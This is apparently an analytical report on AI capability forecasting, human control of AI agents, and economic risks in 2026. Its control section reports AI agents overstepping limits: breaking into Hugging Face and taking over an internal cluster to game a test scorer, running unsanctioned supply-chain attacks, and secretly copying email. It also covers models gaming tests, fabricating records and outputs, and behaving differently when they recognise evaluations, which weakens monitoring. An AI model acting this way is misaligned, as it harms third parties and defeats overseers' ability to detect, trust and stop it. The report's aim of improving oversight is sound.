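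The tasks in these studies are mostly ordinary tests with known answers, and the models are open ones that researchers can examine, so none of the studies covers what the critics most want to know. A method that predicts a test score to within two points may fail on a long cyberattack, where the score depends on p^50, the chance of completing 50 steps in a row when each succeeds with probability p.

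### How forecasts and measures have fared

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In the many-step example, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, so the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate halves at regular intervals.

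Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 7 and the second by about 17. Estimates for individual models are even less stable. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

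A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

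Newer models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Most of the tasks used to measure the original horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at no less than 16 hours and described any higher figure as unreliable with METR's existing tasks. A longer test is expensive because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each task. METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

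The Epoch Capabilities Index has been a steadier guide, and extending its recent trend of about 14 points a year would have predicted later scores well. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, which would mean almost three doublings a year. But the index combines different skills in one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but is three points behind it in software engineering.

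Scores on some individual tests rose from very low to nearly perfect in a short time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard maths problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, but on a later version of the test from which Epoch AI had removed errors.

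Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.5% for the best frontier model at the test's release in March 2026. On the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's neutral software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The difference came from the software around the model. Neither test measures a dangerous ability, but they show that a score near zero is a poor guide to scores a year later.

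Expert forecasters have often underestimated progress on such tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, had done so on three tests of maths, knowledge and reading, and that recent results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Expertise didn't help much in the institute's 2022 tournament of 169 people. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

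Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked its panel in 2026 to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. If that is right, both forecasts were too low almost as soon as the panel made them.

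METR's own staff have also had trouble predicting AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher concedes that progress by February had already made it implausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026.

But forecasters don't always err in this direction, so a regulator can't correct expert forecasts by simply raising them all slightly. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that its writer's December 2024 predictions for the year ahead were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The combined forecast of all participants in the same exercise was about right on test scores and too low on revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

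High test scores can also overstate how well a model performs at work. Naam uses company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. If the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, a 41-fold gap amounts to less than two years of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

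Other evidence supports him on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the top two on its index. These results are reassuring about jobs that need judgment, but less so about computer attacks, where a program can check whether a break-in worked.

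### Why compute alone predicts less than it did

A scaling law applies to one way of training. When researchers find a better way, the same compute produces a better model and the curve moves. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. It can go into the formula:

L = L∞ + a(EC)^(−b)

E is efficiency relative to the methods developers used when they fitted the curve. If compute and efficiency each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example, C grows 27-fold in three years and EC grows 729-fold. Someone who tracks only compute misses half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and companies can keep efficiency gains secret more easily than compute growth.

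A single value of E is too simple, though, because better methods have raised some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models did better at maths for the same pretraining compute, while the limits on knowledge-test scores hardly moved.

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning and longer running time because L describes the model before either has any effect. This is how GPT-4o and o3 could differ so much at almost the same loss. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

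Anthropic may be the most important recent case. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 for the true factor. METR ruled out more computing power as the explanation, and its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

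That share is much less certain than the speed-up itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that could show which of the two accounts is right. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

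The speed-up surprised close observers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several prominent forecasters then moved their warnings to earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, although Mother Jones notes that the most extreme predictions remain outliers.

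If AI does speed up research this much, forecasting gets harder because the growth of E then depends on how capable the models are, and their capability depends on E. A small error in this year's forecast becomes a larger one next year.

### What a useful forecasting record would look like

For now, aggregate trends are fairly predictable over a year or so. A developer can forecast the pretraining loss of its next model, and an outsider can extrapolate a capability index. Nobody has shown that they can forecast when a particular dangerous ability will appear, and Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI couldn't foresee when its models would gain certain abilities.

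AI may gain abilities that nobody had considered in advance. In *AI #197*, thezvi warns that this will happen, after discussing news of a cryptographic advance serious enough for the US government and several large technology companies to urge a rapid change to new forms of encryption. The details, including what part AI had played, were unclear when he wrote, so this is a possible example rather than a proven one.

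Developers could settle much of the question by registering forecasts with an outside body before each large training run. A forecast would name a specific ability and a range, such as the model completing a certain 50-step attack on a simulated network in 20% to 45% of attempts. It would also state the number of attempts, the software around the model and how long the model may run. Otherwise the developer could later choose conditions that made the forecast come true. Outsiders would then run the test, and they would need a way to handle models that recognise they are being tested.

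If a developer forecasts ranges with 90% confidence, about 45 out of 50 results should fall inside them. A developer whose ranges contain the result only 60% of the time would get about 30. Fifty forecasts are enough to tell the two apart, but five are too few, because the expected counts would be 4.5 and 3. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, since a forecast of 0% to 100% is always right. They should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that the next model will improve as much as the last one did.

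The outside body should also count the dangerous abilities that no one forecast, because a company could predict all 50 listed abilities correctly and still miss an unlisted one that causes damage.

If developers predicted the abilities of several generations of models accurately, that would support their claim that they can scale and still prepare safeguards in time. Otherwise, they would have to test for dangerous abilities repeatedly during training and be ready to stop, since they couldn't rely on a forecast made at the start to know when those abilities would appear.

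## Is human control keeping pace with capability?

A developer that can't forecast when a dangerous ability will appear has to catch problems as they happen. Control here means that a system stays within what its operators authorised, that people notice when it doesn't, and that they can then stop it. The corresponding measures are violations per run, time to detection and time to containment. The times matter as much as the rate. A system that oversteps every day may be safer than one that oversteps once a year, if operators catch the first within seconds and don't notice the second for a week.

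In its first report, in September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI similarly described loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents communicated with one another anyway, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did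 not intend to release.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says that days of extra effort did not improve their scores.

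OpenAI quotes a few of the other 500 agents that called the attack unethical and left, but many may have been busy with something else rather than refusing to take part.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage, then rebuilds the affected service |
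| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's security staff, and OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face made the attack public three days before OpenAI's alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

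OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, but that was eight days after the break-in started and almost eight weeks after its own staff had first seen the behaviour, so the main failure was in noticing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Better AI research wouldn't have fixed that, though better communication between teams might have.

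The delay also had consequences inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents returned to the company's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Operators stop an agent through the machines it runs on, so an agent that controls those machines could make itself much harder to stop. OpenAI's account does not mention the agents doing this.

Stuart Russell told a summit in November that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI more cautiously calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible. Russell's description is closer to the ordinary meaning of "lost control", because the agents did things nobody had authorised, and for days OpenAI couldn't stop them because it didn't know about them. The loss was temporary, however, and ended once people looked.

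OpenAI's best defence is that it already had better safeguards and hadn't switched them on for these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them afterwards, when it knew what to look for. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

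OpenAI has since paused some of its training and changed its rules. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that it tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hid information from the public. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman rejects this description, though he called the incident a complete mistake. He argued that companies can make AI safe only by exposing it to real use in stages, because some risks appear only in use. That argument is reasonable for products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part.

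### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In early August, Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

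On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour.

These cases are hard to compare because the companies rarely say how many runs went well. A British government body did.

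### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave seven models a task on simulated computer networks, with 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs (about 8%). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to win approval for it, but the project's human maintainer refused.

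| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent. AISI says most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The 95% confidence interval around the overall rate would be about 4% to 14% if the runs were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be partly due to chance.

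AISI noticed much faster than OpenAI did, but an agent still had three days to act on the live internet. The behaviour began on 25 July, general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

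The 8% figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would do this. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately given the agents internet access, without telling them what they were not allowed to do there. In some runs it had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

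The test shows that the models can do this without anyone asking them to. Misconfiguration doesn't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Even a very low rate in ordinary use could add up. If, to use invented numbers, normal safeguards reduced the 8% rate by a factor of 100,000 and agents worldwide carried out 100 million tasks a day, they would still overstep in about 80 of those tasks every day.

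In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra more safely, by having another language model simulate everything the agent touched. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned activity than in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, again with the filters off. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of a trend than a list of incidents, because AISI gave both models the same kind of test. However, Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation, so the results are weaker evidence about the real world.

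### Models that recognise tests

A test of an AI model is useful only if the model later behaves roughly as it did during the test. When a model detects that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness, it may behave in the way its evaluators seem to want.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being evaluated 1–2% of the time, and an experimental model with more reinforcement learning did so 20.6% of the time. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. On that evidence, tests make models look safer than they are.

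OpenAI found the opposite in November 2026. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in a test of whether agents respect warnings than in similar real situations. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

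The models' success depended on what they guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose made a large one. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

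A forum experiment with Anthropic's models points back toward Hobbhahn's conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task on which models often cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 recognises a test, the examiner could therefore underestimate its cheating about fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

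These results are less contradictory than they look. The forum sentence both revealed a test and hinted at what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the hint was what changed behaviour. Because this effect can make a model look either safer or more dangerous, a regulator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score.

Models also get better at spotting tests with every generation, according to an OpenAI finding reported by Infobae. A simulation that one model treats as real may look artificial to the next, for instance because the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses the limits of each of the company's methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that AISI has warned British policymakers that monitoring is advancing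 too slowly compared with the models.

### Can people rely on the written reasoning?

Before it acts, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Another program can read them and alert staff if the steps suggest the model may do something it shouldn't. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that they were probably acting without authorisation, and carried on. OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

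Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model will do. Nothing in how a model works guarantees this, because developers mostly reward the result rather than the honesty of the steps. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less dependable for monitoring. This weakened the method in the same months that the company began to rely on it more heavily.

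This also affects the figures on test recognition, which count only cases where a model mentions the test in writing. If newer models recognise tests without mentioning them, the measured rate could fall while the real rate rises. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to fix the problem may make this awareness less visible without making it less common.

Records of what an agent did can also be unreliable. More than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained false outputs that agents had produced deliberately. The false outputs that the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. The investigators found no case of an agent altering the original record, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, investigators will need logs that agents can't write to.

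Pachocki writes in a post for OpenAI that results get harder to interpret as systems become more capable. One alternative is to have other AI systems check a model's actions for failures, regardless of what it writes. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But someone has to check the auditing agents too, and OpenAI develops both the agents and the models they audit.

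### Reasons for more confidence

No known incident in 2026 has caused major damage. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm from its own test. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI, however, says that several attempts in its test failed only narrowly, because a person was paying attention.

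The circumstances were also unusual, since most people don't give an agent an impossible task, remove its safeguards and let it run for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers can fix part of this problem by rewarding a model for saying that a task is broken, which OpenAI says it now does more often.

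A publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were seems unlikely, though Out-Law reports that some observers suspected one. AISI sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes, and OpenAI was sued.

Companies can also learn from failures. OpenAI paused internal use of one model after incidents and built new tests based on them. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use, which partly answers the worry that test results reveal nothing about ordinary behaviour. AI may speed up such repairs. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, had fixed the failures they were aimed at. If this works widely, control could improve along with capability. But someone has to identify a failure before an automated researcher can be aimed at it, and OpenAI's security leaders didn't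 recognise the message board as a problem even after it had caused an outage.

Developers' own ratings also sound reassuring, but they give outsiders limited information about risk. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. The new rating is still good, but it is worse than the last one, and outsiders can't tell from the words whether the risk grew by a tenth or tenfold. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model available, while AISI found that it attacked without permission more often than its predecessors. Both could be true, because AISI removed the filters and put the model under pressure. If so, "most aligned" is a poor guide to how the model behaves when safeguards fail.

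Outsiders have begun to check such claims. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the independent research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project agreed in November. Under the project, Transluce staff work at OpenAI and examine whether the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

### A growing gap or better reporting

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The number alone can't show whether control is getting worse. The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly:

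reported incidents = N × p × d × r

The number of reported incidents is the product of the number of agent runs, the chance that a run includes an incident, the share of incidents that someone detects, and the share of those that the developer reports. If the number of runs triples while the detection and reporting rates both double, reports rise twelvefold even if the agents behave no worse. The number of runs and both rates have probably risen in 2026. Companies use more agents, they searched old records after July, and OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems in September.

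There is also some evidence that p has risen. In simulations, AISI found a rate more than four times as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own analysis relates more directly to scaling. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and communicated without permission. More reinforcement learning made this behaviour more common because the training rewarded it. Agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort then drove most of the incident. More compute therefore contributed both during training and when the model ran, although OpenAI hopes that better rewards will reverse the effect.

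Capability has grown since July. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network where AISI had planted no route to success. Both Astra models took control of the target in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4, at a cost of $168. The network was small and had no security staff to respond, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

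Even so, 15.4 hours is a useful benchmark for control. In July, OpenAI took eight days to begin stopping its agents, about twelve times as long. A 30-minute limit would be more than fast enough, provided an alert goes off.

METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. The most useful records would also cover runs without incidents. Each incident record would include which safeguards were on, when the agent first overstepped, who noticed, how long it took to stop the agent and what harm resulted. A year of such records from several companies would let anyone check whether detection and containment are speeding up faster than the agents are.

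## Economic risks: jobs, investment and electricity

An AI system that works as its developers intended and always stays within its authority can still create externalities, harming people who had no say in building it. A company may use it instead of hiring a graduate. Investors lend money for the data centres it runs in, and those data centres draw power from a grid that their neighbours also pay for.

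### Fewer first jobs

As more compute makes models more capable, they can do more tasks for less than a person's wage. Companies can respond by laying people off, but it is easier to stop replacing those who leave, which first hurts people trying to enter the profession. Their work may also be easier to automate. A new accountant mostly has textbook knowledge, which a language model can also learn, while an experienced one knows which clients tend to hide things.

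In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

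Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

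Total employment among young people fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Employment across all ages rose by about 6% in the sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses, and they don't claim to have estimated how much of the gap AI caused.

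Their own checks give reasons for caution. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well left 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point relative decline to a 3-point relative gain. But AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. Another reason for caution is that the decline is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

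Government records show something similar. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of workers in their early twenties fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the case that AI was the cause, since very few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

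The real cause may be remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. Companies that adopted it during the pandemic may therefore have come to prefer experienced staff. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean that occupations fall in exactly the same order on both.

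A study of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from 2017 to 2025. When it considered AI alone, the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5 percentage points by 2025, relative to occupations with low exposure. Considering remote work alone gave about the same result. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The study estimates that remote work shifted about one in 20 new financial analyst hires from junior to senior, relative to carpenter hires.

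The Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as the explanation, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work explained rising unemployment among young graduates better than AI did.

But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the 18-point difference shrank only to 15 points. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. One counted employees at American firms until mid-2026, and the other measured the junior share of hires in four countries until 2025. That share can fall when companies increase senior hiring, even if they hire as many juniors as before.

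More time should help to settle this. If the shift to remote work is largely over, it will become harder to blame that shift for a gap that keeps widening as models improve. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end before the most capable models of 2026 existed.

Unemployment figures show less of a problem. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café is still employed, only in a less exposed job. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations, and concludes that AI probably isn't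 driving the weak job market. That is good evidence against AI as the main cause of all youth unemployment, but AI could still be having a smaller effect on some office jobs.

Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to consider a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement. When it required judgement, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners.

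These findings come from a questionnaire rather than from hiring decisions. They still suggest that scaling could make the harm worse, because better models can take over tasks that now require judgement. A company that trains a beginner pays for the training, but a competitor can later hire the trained employee. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and AI lets it do so while still getting the work done. If they all do this, the whole industry will be short of experienced staff in ten years.

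Economists worry more about the future than about these figures. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warn that AI could become "radically more powerful" over the next decade and cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, as quoted in The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. They want more research, new policies and new institutions. Business Today's *Rare global appeal by 200+ experts* (2026) notes that they don't ask for a slowdown.

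Erik Brynjolfsson helped organise the letter a month before reporting that he could find no widespread job losses. The two positions are consistent because the letter is about models that don't exist yet. But the letter is a forecast, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong in both directions.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Scaling requires companies to pay for chips and buildings years before they know what customers will pay for the resulting models. Scaling laws can predict a model's average error, but not its revenue. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune), and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE).

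These companies are also borrowing much more, which exposes lenders as well as shareholders to losses if the investments fail. The Bank of England estimates that AI-related bonds from the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest data centres, will more than double to over $305 billion this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the hyperscalers' share of such bonds at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The two estimates probably differ because the institutions count different bonds.

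Many of the deals are also circular, so one company's wrong forecast can cause losses at the others and their lenders. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to spend $30 billion on computing from a cloud company. The cloud company shows this promise to its lenders, borrows $20 billion to build a data centre and spends most of the loan on the chipmaker's chips. Everyone's forecasts look good at this point. But if the developer earns half of what it expected, it can't keep its promise, the cloud company struggles to repay its lenders, and the chipmaker loses both future sales and much of its investment.

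*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports on an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Together, the deals exchanged about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

Investors who borrow to buy AI shares can spread losses further. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, bought partly with a $60 loan, and the lender caps the loan at 60% of the shares' value. If the price falls 20%, the shares are worth $80 and the cap drops to $48. An investor without spare cash has to sell $30 of shares to get back within the limit, which leaves $50 of shares and a $30 loan. The 20% fall has forced the investor to sell more than a third of the shares, and if many investors sell at once, the price falls again.

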